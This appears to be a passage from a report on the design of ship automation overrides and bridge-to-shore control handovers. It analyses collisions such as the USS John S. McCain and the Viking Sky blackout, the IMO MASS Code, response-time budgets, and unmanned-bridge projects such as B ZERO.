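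The Court's 12 contributing factors include supervision, haste and distraction, but not the design of the controls. Training may not explain everything, because two other officers who held the endorsement came to the bridge, and one of them took over the thruster controls and tried to regain command of the ship. If so many people can overlook the active mode for almost 13 minutes, the way the bridge displays it should be examined too. The investigators worked out the mode from the thrusters' movements, since under autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one steered. An officer could in theory use the same clue, but it is far too subtle for an emergency.

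### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On the American destroyer John S. McCain, the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Sailors were moving propeller control from the helm to a separate console called the lee helm. One of them accidentally moved the steering there as well, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The helmsman's wheel stopped working, although somebody at the lee helm could have steered the ship at any time.

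According to GlobalSpec, the collision came about three minutes after the report of lost steering. It happened at 05:24, so the helmsman must have reported the problem at about 05:21. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* records that ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The crew's response made the turn worse. The sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port propeller, so the starboard one pushed the bow to port, towards the tanker. The bridge team did not notice the mismatch. People at the emergency steering position in the stern then moved the rudder to port by mistake, which delayed the attempt to turn away. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* includes both errors among the NTSB findings it reproduces.

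The procedure for lost steering included pressing an override button, but nobody pressed it. Paradies (2019), writing for a company that teaches accident analysis, explains that the helmsman and other sailors thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge on the bridge thought it would only select manual mode, which the helm was already in, so she believed they could skip that step. A clear label on the button would not have helped much when the crew disagreed about where it would send control.

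In the computer-assisted steering modes, two people had to act before steering moved from one console to another. The ship was in backup manual mode, which removed that safeguard, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB releases its analysis of the USS John S. McCain collision*. Soule, in a commentary on the investigation, notes that this was the ship's usual mode and that sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control. It remains unclear who transferred the steering, because both sailors involved reported that they had been transferring control of the propellers.

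The NTSB found that the probable cause was the navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and it issued seven safety recommendations. The lessons in Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* include the procedures for transferring control and the decision to move propeller control in a congested waterway. The navy also decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which crews preferred in a survey. An admiral in charge of ship programmes called the helm controls "overly complex", according to Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Physical throttles fix only part of what went wrong. A pair of levers makes unequal throttles easier to see and feel, but it doesn't show the helmsman that another console controls the rudder.

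### Viking Sky, 2019

Sometimes a person takes over when the ship can no longer be controlled. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway and came within a ship's length of running aground with more than 1,300 people on board, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). The diesel generators had too little lubricating oil in their tanks. As the ship pitched and rolled, the oil pressure fell and automatic protection shut the engines down to prevent damage. The blackout lasted 39 minutes, according to The Maritime Executive's *Report Contends Viking Sky Was Non-Compliant and Should Not Have Sailed* (2024).

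After the blackout, nobody on the bridge could have steered the Viking Sky to safety. Whether the crew could have prevented the blackout depends on how they managed the oil beforehand. The tanks were 28 to 40 percent full, while the engine maker recommended 68 to 70 percent, according to Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019). gCaptain reports that 18 alarms for low oil level or volume registered between 05:00 and 09:04 that morning. The blackout came in the afternoon, at least three hours after the last of those alarms.

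The investigators' findings therefore suggest that the crew could probably have prevented the blackout by adding oil that morning or before sailing. The failure was not the crew's alone, because NSIA also found that the design of the oil tanks did not comply with SOLAS. It recommended that the shipyard strengthen its design process and check its other ships. The engineers also may not have understood from the alarms how little margin they had. Shortly after the accident, the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the oil had been low but within set limits, and that the level alarms had not gone off when the ship began crossing the exposed stretch of coast, according to Seatrade Cruise News' *Low oil pressure likely caused Viking Sky engine failure*. In its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the authority agrees that too little oil caused the blackout but rejects some of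 NSIA's other conclusions.

A designer could let the bridge delay a protective shutdown for a few seconds, long enough for the oil to flow back after a heavy roll. But an engine without oil can soon wreck itself, which would leave the ship without power for much longer than the shutdown would have. The problem is harder for a remote operations centre, because an operator ashore can add oil only if the ship has equipment that can do it without a crew.

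### What a good override needs

An override should work even when the system it stops has failed, which is why the MASS Code calls for it to be independent. If the override is a button on the navigation system's touchscreen, a frozen screen disables both. A separate switch with its own power supply and connection to the steering gear avoids that, though the person and the machine still depend on the same rudder. The Code's initial survey should test a ship's autonomous functions and its connection to any remote centre. During that survey, a surveyor could freeze the software and then try to take over with the rudder hard over.

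Every control position should also show, in the same words and the same place, who or what is controlling the rudder and engines. The indication should come from the live connection, because a light that shows only which button somebody pressed can mislead a crew, as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

An officer may not read even a good sign in an emergency, so the system should respond when somebody uses a disconnected control. If an officer pushes a lever while the autopilot is on, an alarm could announce "Autopilot on, lever not connected". That would have addressed the misunderstanding on Manawanui. Alternatively, a firm movement of the lever could disengage the autopilot, much as pressing the brake in a car switches off cruise control. The officer would then not need to know whether the autopilot was on. But somebody could lean on a lever and disengage the autopilot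 without noticing, so the system would need to ignore small movements and sound an alarm whenever the autopilot disengaged.

For a routine transfer, the person giving up control should offer it and the person receiving it should accept. Control stays where it was until they accept. The receiver should then make a small rudder change and say aloud that the rudder has followed. This takes a few seconds and catches a transfer to the wrong console, or of only one propeller, before the ship is in danger.

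Designers must also decide what happens just after an override. If the rudder jumps to wherever the wheel is, the ship may swing violently. A rule like Aratere's 2-degree limit prevents this but can block an urgent takeover. Another solution is to transfer control immediately and move the rudder at a steady rate towards the new order. The override should release both steering and speed unless the officer chooses otherwise, because an officer who is busy turning may not realise the system is still setting the engines. Afterwards the system should keep detecting ships and giving warnings, but it shouldn't resume steering until somebody tells it to. A system that re-engages by itself after a minute could undo the turn the officer has just made.

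### Making takeover easy without inviting mistakes

The John S. McCain and Aratere cases suggest opposite lessons about adding steps to a transfer of control. On the destroyer, steering was accidentally transferred away from the person using it, and requiring a second person to act might have prevented this. On the ferry, the crew urgently needed to take the wheel back from a machine, and extra conditions delayed them. A system can reasonably require two people to give control away, but recovering it in an emergency should take one person and one action, and should always bring control to the same place.

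How heavily to guard a takeover button against accidental presses depends on how well the crew know the guard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet needs two emergency takeovers a year. With a plain button, 1 percent of them fail, but people also press the button by accident ten times a year, and 1 percent of those accidents put a ship in danger. That makes 0.12 dangerous events a year. If people have to hold the button for five seconds, accidental takeovers might fall to one every two years. But if 5 percent of genuine attempts now fail because people let go too early, the total is about 0.105, which is hardly any better. If training cuts those failures to 2 percent, the total drops to 0.045. An owner who adds a guard should therefore also have the crew practise using it.

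A malicious takeover needs different protection. On a crewed ship, a locked bridge door can keep intruders away from a simple override, so the officer doesn't need a password in an emergency. A locked door can't stop commands sent over a network, so the ship has to verify who sent them. The remote operator should prove their identity at the start of the watch, because mistyping a password when a collision is a minute away is no safer than holding a button too briefly. If people are on board, an override on the bridge should also be able to block commands from shore. Otherwise an attacker who took over the remote centre's account could keep the crew from steering.

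### Handing over between ship and shore

A remote operations centre adds a second set of consoles, which the officer on the bridge can't see. In their review of research on autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They distinguish remote supervision, in which the operator watches and intervenes only if necessary, from remote control, in which the operator steers in real time. The same desk may be used for both, so an operator can mistake one for the other, just as an officer can fail to notice that the autopilot is on. An operator who looks after several ships can also send an order to the wrong one unless each set of controls clearly shows the ship's name.

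In an orderly handover from a crewed bridge, the operator ashore first studies the traffic and the ship's condition. The officer on the bridge offers control, the operator accepts, and the ship's equipment makes the change and confirms it to both. The operator then orders a small rudder change while the officer watches the result. The officer should keep monitoring the traffic until this test succeeds.

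If the link fails partway through a handover, the two sides may disagree about who is steering. If the centre sends its acceptance and hears nothing back, it can't tell whether the acceptance never arrived or the confirmation was lost. Adding another acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sends the last message can never be sure that it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that try to agree on the time of an attack by messengers who may be captured.

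The ship can avoid having two people in control, or none, if its own equipment keeps the only valid record of who has control. The centre's control could also expire if the ship receives no signal from it for a set time, such as ten seconds. The table shows what would happen on a ship with an officer on the bridge.

| When the link fails | What the centre knows | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bridge's offer arrives | Nothing has changed | Bridge |
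| Before the centre's acceptance reaches the ship | It has accepted, without confirmation | Bridge |
| After the ship records the acceptance, before the confirmation arrives | It has accepted, without confirmation | Centre, then bridge after ten seconds |
| After the confirmation arrives | It had control, but the signals have stopped | Centre, then bridge after ten seconds |

A ship at 15 knots travels about 77 metres in those ten seconds. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but take control away from the centre at every brief interruption. When the time runs out, an alarm on the bridge should alert the officer to steer, and the centre's screen should stop showing that the centre has control.

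If the link to shore is lost with nobody on board, there is no officer to take back control. The autonomous navigation system has to carry on by itself, if it can do so safely, or put the ship into a fallback state. The Code uses that term for a predefined state for when the ship can't stay within its operational envelope, the limits of what it can do safely. The owner has to decide between the two before the handover begins, because nobody ashore can choose once the link is lost.

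The link may also come back after a few seconds and fail again. If control returned to the centre automatically each time, it could pass back and forth during a turn, with the officer and the operator each undoing the other's orders. Whoever took over when the link failed should therefore keep control until both sides complete a new handover.

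## Whether there is time to intervene

A person can arrive too late to use an override, even if it works and its controls are clearly marked. On Manawanui, the commanding officer reached the bridge 83 seconds after the officer of the watch reported a loss of steering, and the ship struck the reef 39 seconds after that. A takeover can succeed only if a person can notice the alert, reach the controls, understand the situation and act while a safe manoeuvre is still possible.

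### Two encounters

When two vessels are heading straight for each other, the time to closest approach is simply the distance between them divided by their closing speed. But the ship has to start turning well before then. If the system detects the other vessel at distance *D*, the two close at speed *V*, and the turn must begin by distance *M*, the time available is (*D* − *M*)/*V*. If a person needs a total time *T*, the condition is:

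(*D* − *M*)/*V* > *T*

Suppose the officer is elsewhere on the ship when the system sends an alert. The officer takes two minutes to notice and answer it, three to reach the bridge, two to understand the traffic, and one to order the turn and see the ship respond. These invented times add up to eight minutes.

In the first encounter, another large ship approaches head-on at a closing speed of 30 knots, or half a mile a minute. The system detects it at six nautical miles, and the turn must begin by the time the ships are two miles apart. They close those four miles in eight minutes. The officer uses all of that time, so stopping to get dressed would make the turn late.

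If the system detects a small craft at only 2.5 miles, the closing speed is 20 knots, and the turn must begin by one mile, the officer has 4.5 minutes to begin the turn but needs 8. The vessels would collide after 7.5 minutes, half a minute before the officer could turn the ship.

Rearranging the condition to *D* > *M* + *VT* shows how far away the system has to detect each vessel.

| Where the officer is | Time needed | Detection distance needed, large ship | Detection distance needed, small craft |
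|---|---|---|---|
| At the controls, following the traffic | 1 minute | 2.5 miles | 1.3 miles |
| On the bridge, busy with something else | 5 minutes | 4.5 miles | 2.7 miles |
| Elsewhere on the ship | 8 minutes | 6 miles | 3.7 miles |

When the small craft is detected at 2.5 miles, only an officer who is already following the traffic can avoid it. An officer doing paperwork on the bridge acts half a minute too late.

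The last safe distance depends on how quickly the ship turns, how much clear water lies beside it, and how close a pass the master will accept.

### How long people take

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel and colleagues asked experienced master mariners about being called to the bridge to help a less experienced officer in a potentially dangerous situation. They also examined whether the answers depended on sea time, traffic, weather and fatigue. According to *Foundation models on the bridge*, the survey suggests that people need minutes to respond and regain situational awareness, including the walk to the controls. The time available in hazardous situations is also several minutes, and it varies a lot.

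Eight minutes is therefore a plausible figure, but the survey doesn't confirm it, because the masters were estimating their own behaviour and nobody timed them. They also assumed an officer would be on the bridge to explain the problem. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, a study of periodically empty bridges, points out that an officer called to one has no colleague to help. The officer has to get all the necessary information from the autonomous navigation system, including any mistakes it has made about the traffic.

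People already at the controls need much less time. The Veitch experiment, with its limits of 20 and 60 seconds, gives some idea of how quickly they can understand and act, but it doesn't show how long people take to wake up or climb the stairs.

Night adds another delay because the eyes can take 20 to 30 minutes to adapt fully to darkness, although they recover much of their sensitivity sooner. A relieving officer must normally wait for this before taking over a watch, but an officer called from a brightly lit cabin with eight minutes to spare can't. Even in ordinary handovers, *Situational awareness preparation in maritime navigational watch handover* found that navigators varied in how long they prepared and seemed to know too little about how long night vision and situational awareness take to develop. Dim lighting in the rooms where officers wait would help, as would a thermal camera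 with a display dim enough not to spoil their night vision.

The time a system allows for a response should be based on officers' slower responses, not their average. Suppose response times follow a bell curve with a mean of eight minutes and a standard deviation of two. If the system allows eight minutes, officers will be late for half of all calls. For 99 percent of them to be in time, it must allow about 12.7 minutes, and so detect the head-on ship at 8.3 miles instead of six.

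An operator in a remote operations centre doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but the link adds a delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. Sending a picture ashore and a command back therefore takes at least half a second, in which two ships closing at 30 knots get about eight metres nearer to each other. This hardly matters in open water, though it could during berthing. If the link were interrupted for a minute, the same ships would close by half a mile, and an operator who is busy with another ship may take more than a minute to respond. IMO's MASS Code requires the link to be good enough for safe operation, taking delay and reliability into account, but sets no maximum delay.

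### A deadline for the operator

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, who co-wrote the criticism of autonomy levels described earlier, has proposed classifying ship automation by whether a person needs to be at the controls. The five degrees of automation in his paper, published in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), range from a ship whose operator must always be at the controls to one that never needs anybody there.

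Rødseth's most useful distinction is between partial and constrained autonomy. With partial autonomy, neither the system nor the officer can determine exactly where the system's limits are, so the officer has to guess how long it is safe to be away and may have to intervene at short notice. With constrained autonomy, designers program the limits so that the system can detect when it is about to need help and alert the officer in time. The officer then has a maximum response time, which Rødseth writes as *T*<sub>OCL</sub>, for "operator command latency". If nobody has responded by then, the system starts a fallback action.

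For this to work, the ship must not enter a situation that only a person can handle unless it can safely remain there for longer than the maximum response time, *T*<sub>OCL</sub>. Rødseth writes *L*(*ŝ*) for how long a situation *ŝ* stays safe without operator action, so *L*(*ŝ*) > *T*<sub>OCL</sub> must hold for every situation requiring a person that the ship could reach next.

This condition is stricter than the one in the two encounters because it covers events that have not happened yet. Suppose the maximum response time is eight minutes and the ship is heading for a shoal ten minutes away. If the navigation system fails now, the officer has ten minutes, which is enough. Three minutes later, the same failure would leave only seven minutes. The system therefore has to call the officer or turn away before the ship is within eight minutes of the shoal, even if everything is still working.

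Rødseth argues that partial autonomy generally saves no more crew than simpler automation, since somebody still has to stay close to the controls. He expects constrained autonomy to reduce the problems of long monitoring, but acknowledges that he and his team had not studied whether it does. He is also unsure how easily designers can find the right limits. Limits on weather or object size may be fairly easy to set, but it is much harder to predict what software trained on examples will fail to recognise.

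### When nobody answers

The MASS Code distinguishes the limits of each system from those of the whole ship. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which it is designed to work, and the system should be able to detect whether it is still inside that range. The ship's operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do safely, including its area of operation, the traffic and weather it can handle, and how work is divided between people and machines.

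A ship might use cameras and radar to detect traffic. If fog makes the cameras unreliable, they are outside their operational design domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope if the radar is good enough for the ship's speed. Under the Code, this is a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state, perhaps by slowing down and sounding fog signals. If the engines don't respond, the fallback fails, and the crew or the remote centre must turn to a contingency plan, such as warning nearby ships and calling for a tug. Under the Code, a ship that is outside its envelope and hasn't reached a fallback state may be in an "unsafe state".

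Chapter 13's examples of alerts include one when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its operational design domain, one when the ship enters a fallback state or detects that it needs to, and one when it leaves its envelope but can't enter a fallback state. Only an alert that comes before the limit gives a person extra time, and the Code doesn't specify how long before, so an owner could technically comply with a ten-second warning.

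Other provisions should help people understand an alert faster. If practicable, one situation should cause no more than one alert, and the alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. The master should receive alerts at all times. The operator should have to go to the collision-avoidance control station to acknowledge an alarm about a dangerous vessel, so nobody can silence it from a cabin. An acknowledgement therefore shows that somebody is at the right controls, but not that they understand the traffic.

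The Code doesn't explicitly treat an unanswered alert as a reason to enter a fallback state. But the envelope includes the tasks assigned to people, so an owner can define it to exclude situations where an officer is needed and none has responded. Without that exclusion, the ship could keep its course while the alarm went on sounding.

The system also needs time to start a fallback manoeuvre. In the head-on encounter, the turn must begin within eight minutes. If the system takes two minutes to plan the manoeuvre, check it and begin, it can wait only six minutes for the officer. The officer who needs eight minutes will then always find that the system has already acted, and will have to work out what it is doing before deciding whether to interrupt. By setting the wait at six minutes, the designer has in practice given this encounter to the system, even if the task list assigns it to the officer.

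A fallback can also gain time for the officer. If the ship in the head-on encounter could drop from 15 knots to 7.5 as soon as it called the officer, the closing speed would fall to 22.5 knots, leaving the officer almost 11 minutes instead of eight. A large ship loses speed gradually, so the real gain would be smaller. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a similar use for a model that interprets camera images. Between the alert and the override, the model suggests one cautious manoeuvre with a short reason, or makes no suggestion, and a person can override the manoeuvre immediately. This may help with hazards that are hard to describe in ordinary navigation software. But an early manoeuvre based on a mistaken reading of the scene could leave the officer with less time.

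### Why a ship can't always stop

A car that can't continue may be able to pull over, but a ship needs a long distance to stop, and wind and current then carry it away. A ship that stops half a nautical mile upwind of a shoal and drifts toward it at two knots will reach it in 15 minutes.

| Where the ship is | What may happen if it stops | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Calm open ocean without traffic | It drifts, usually safely for hours | Hold course at low speed |
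| Open ocean in a storm | It turns side-on to the waves and rolls heavily | Keep moving slowly into the waves |
| Busy traffic lane | Ships behind it have to avoid it | Continue along the lane at reduced speed |
| Close to shore with wind blowing towards land | It drifts aground | Head for open water, or anchor if it is shallow enough |
| Narrow channel | It drifts aground or blocks the channel | Continue to a wider stretch |

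The alternatives depend on equipment that may have failed. A ship can't head into the waves without engines, and an anchor is useless in water thousands of metres deep. The Code therefore allows several fallback states. Under the Code, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time if the risk assessment shows this is needed. A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk.

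Rødseth avoids the word "safe" for these states because nobody can define one that protects a ship against every outside force. He cites the classification society DNV GL, which distinguishes a minimum risk condition, which the ship may be able to maintain only for a while, from a last resort, which it can maintain until help arrives. His examples of last-resort actions are dropping anchor and shutting down propulsion, but neither is right everywhere. When Viking Sky's engines shut down automatically to prevent damage, the storm carried the ship almost onto the shore. Shutting down propulsion can't be the last resort if the ship would drift ashore in three hours and help is five hours away.

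### Dynamic positioning

Crews on vessels with dynamic positioning have worked with similar deadlines for decades, but they may have only seconds to intervene. If the thrusters lose power, the vessel drifts off with the wind and current. If the system receives a false position, it may drive the vessel hard in the wrong direction.

Suppose a supply vessel is holding position 20 metres from a platform when a false signal makes it accelerate towards the platform at 0.05 metres per second squared. After 20 seconds it has covered 10 metres and is moving at one metre per second. If full reverse thrust slows it at the same rate, it needs the other 10 metres to stop. The operator therefore has 20 seconds to notice the movement, understand it and reverse the thrust.

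In general, if the gap is *D* and the acceleration is *a*, the operator has √(*D*/*a*) seconds. Doubling the time takes four times the distance, so the vessel would have to stay 80 metres away to give the operator 40 seconds. Each extra metre adds less time than the one before, whereas each extra mile between two ships closing at a steady speed adds the same amount.

Nobody could reach the bridge from a cabin in 20 seconds. In *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships*, Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem therefore class dynamic positioning as automatic and require an operator at all times to deal with anything outside its expected conditions, such as an obstacle. They intend fallback mainly for cases in which the operator can't intervene properly, for example because the link is lost or events move too fast.

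Offshore practice relies on redundancy and preset limits as well as quick operators. Under IMO's guidelines for dynamic positioning, vessels in the two higher of three equipment classes should not lose position when a single active component, such as a thruster or generator, fails. Drilling crews also set a distance from the well at which they prepare to disconnect, and a greater distance at which they disconnect. If disconnecting takes 60 seconds and the vessel is drifting at half a metre per second, it will move another 30 metres before the crew finishes. If the pipe to the well can tolerate only 50 metres of drift, the crew must start disconnecting by the time the vessel has drifted 20 metres.

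Duplicate equipment can't remove every danger. In September 2012, the dynamic positioning of the diving-support vessel Bibby Topaz failed in the North Sea while two divers were working on the seabed. As the vessel drifted, the line supplying one diver with breathing gas snagged and broke. He had only a few minutes of emergency gas, but survived for about half an hour until the crew brought the vessel back and his colleague recovered him. Holding position is the obvious fallback for a vessel with divers below, as well as its normal task, so the crew lost the fallback when the positioning failed.

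The International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body for offshore contractors, has reviewed its members' reports of lost position for many years. Members report voluntarily, so the reviews are better evidence of how losses happen than of how often they happen. The crew of a merchant ship in open water usually has minutes to intervene, rather than the seconds available on these offshore vessels, but the offshore experience is still a reason to set the limits and prepare the response in advance.

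### Leaving the bridge empty

Several projects propose leaving the bridge empty for part of an ocean voyage while the crew stays on board. In its paper *B0*, the electrical engineering company ABB proposed a conditionally and periodically unmanned bridge, mainly to use the crew more efficiently and reduce fatigue. *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* describes a similar Finnish concept. In the project *Safely leaving the bridge unattended for periods of time*, the Dutch research institute MARIN is examining whether this could improve safety, efficiency and watchkeepers' work-life balance.

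MARIN compares the idea to the unattended engine room, which ships already have. An alarm calls an engineer when something needs attention, and many faults allow time to respond. But an engine room contains only the ship's own machinery, while navigation also involves other vessels, whose crews may turn unexpectedly or fail to keep a lookout themselves.

When the bridge is empty, the officer isn't expected to supervise the system while it stays within its limits, so *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* predicts less boredom and fatigue from supervision. This is an advantage over having someone watch a system that nearly always works. But an officer who takes over starts with no knowledge of the traffic, and until then nobody is looking out of the window for boats the system has missed.

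#### B ZERO

The German B ZERO project (also written B0 | BZERO) set out to let a cargo ship navigate for up to eight hours without anyone on the bridge. According to Fraunhofer CML's *Project Description*, officers could do other work in the meantime. Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim* (2021), list 15 factors and preliminary limits that determine when the system must call an officer. Some require the officer to take over the watch. For others, the officer assesses the situation and may choose one of the system's proposed manoeuvres, leave the system in control or take over.

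| What the system detects | Default limit | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| A close pass for which the ship must give way | Within 1.5 miles, in 12 minutes or less | Assesses |
| A close pass for which the other vessel must give way | Within 1.5 miles, in 15 minutes or less | Assesses |
| Loss of a radar target that transmits no data | Within 12 miles | Assesses |
| Poor visibility | 3 miles or less | Assesses |
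| Strong wind | Force 8 or more | Takes over |
| An area marked as unsuitable for the system | 12 minutes away or less | Takes over |
| Failure of essential equipment, such as radar or steering gear | Any failure | Takes over |

In the head-on encounter, the ships close at 30 knots, so they are six miles apart when the 12-minute limit is reached. If the turn has to begin by two miles, the officer has eight minutes, exactly the time assumed earlier. The limit protects the ship only if the sensors detect the other vessel early enough. They detect the small craft at 2.5 miles, only 7.5 minutes before the collision, so the officer would be too late even though the system would call at once.

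The system should normally prevent close passes by itself, so a call of this kind means its ordinary avoidance hasn't worked. The officer will then probably face a difficult encounter with little time. Choosing one of the system's proposed manoeuvres may be faster than working out a new one, but those proposals come from the same system that has just failed to resolve the encounter.

The system cannot warn the officer before equipment fails. If the radar fails, the ship needs enough clear water and distance from other traffic to remain safe until somebody reaches the bridge. Some other calls to the bridge are predictable. During voyage planning, the project marks shallow water, areas with vessel traffic services, dangerous areas and places where bad weather is likely as unsuitable, so the officer can know hours ahead when to be on the bridge.

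The limits are based on judgement rather than measurements of how fast officers respond. Six project partners, four of them with nautical experience, answered a questionnaire and then discussed the results with the other partners in two workshops. The partners left several limits undefined, including the one for heavy traffic, and agreed that the master should be able to adjust many of the values. A master whose officers are slow to reach the bridge could therefore ask for a call 20 minutes before a close pass, and so regain some of the authority lost under the designers' default.

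Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, compared this arrangement with an ordinary watch on the open sea. They built 63 fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of a larger one. Of the system hazards they examined, a failed takeover between system and officer was the most likely, with an estimated probability of 4.8 percent.

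For encounters involving a blackout or machinery failure, they still estimated a total collision probability about 40 percent lower with the unattended bridge, and a probability of foundering (sinking in heavy weather) about a tenth as high. They reason that an accident on a conventional bridge may need only the crew to fail, while on the unattended bridge both the system and the crew must fail. But they estimated that a collision after a blackout was about three times as likely with nobody on the bridge. With the system down, the crew doesn't learn in time that another ship is on a collision course.

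The argument from two barriers is strongest if the failures are independent. Yildiz and colleagues estimate a 2.6 percent probability that the system's collision avoidance fails. If takeovers fail 4.8 percent of the time regardless of the encounter, both fail in about 0.12 percent of cases. But the encounters in which the system fails may also be those that leave the officer least time. If half of the takeovers in those encounters came too late, the figure would be 1.3 percent, about ten times as high. The probabilities come from older literature, preliminary tests of components and expert opinion, so the comparison is better evidence of where the design is weak than of which bridge is safer.

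A follow-up by Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel (2025), *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition*, recommends working first on failures that are both likely and connected to many others. For a blackout, an obvious measure would be an alarm and a basic traffic display with their own batteries. Fraunhofer CML's *Newsletter 3 23* (2023) describes B ZERO as successfully implemented, with the system alerting an officer when it needs help in unclear situations.

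#### The Polaris ore carrier

The study by Avikus, Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS is at an earlier stage. It concerns a 325,000-deadweight-ton ore carrier that spends much of its time on the open ocean. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, Polaris will use the ship's operating data to decide where to set the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge, taking crew response times into account. Avikus will set the technical requirements, HD Hyundai will make any design changes to the ship, and ABS will assess safety and compliance with the rules.

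The partners announced no thresholds when they launched the study in June 2026. Avikus's co-chief executive, Jaeho Kang, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. Avikus would benefit if he is right, so his forecast is not independent evidence that the idea is ready.

Basing the boundary on response times is better than relying on a workshop's judgement, provided somebody measures them properly. Records of past voyages can show how often the ship met other traffic and how far away its radar detected it, but not how long an officer takes to reach an empty bridge, because the bridge always had an officer on it. Polaris could measure this by calling officers without warning at different hours, including during sleep if the final arrangement would let them sleep. An observer on the bridge would keep the watch and record when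 each officer arrived and when they could correctly describe the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. A ship this large also responds slowly, so the last moment to begin a safe manoeuvre comes early. If an officer takes 13 minutes to be ready in one call out of a hundred, the boundary has to allow for 13 minutes plus the ship's own response time, even if most officers are ready in six.
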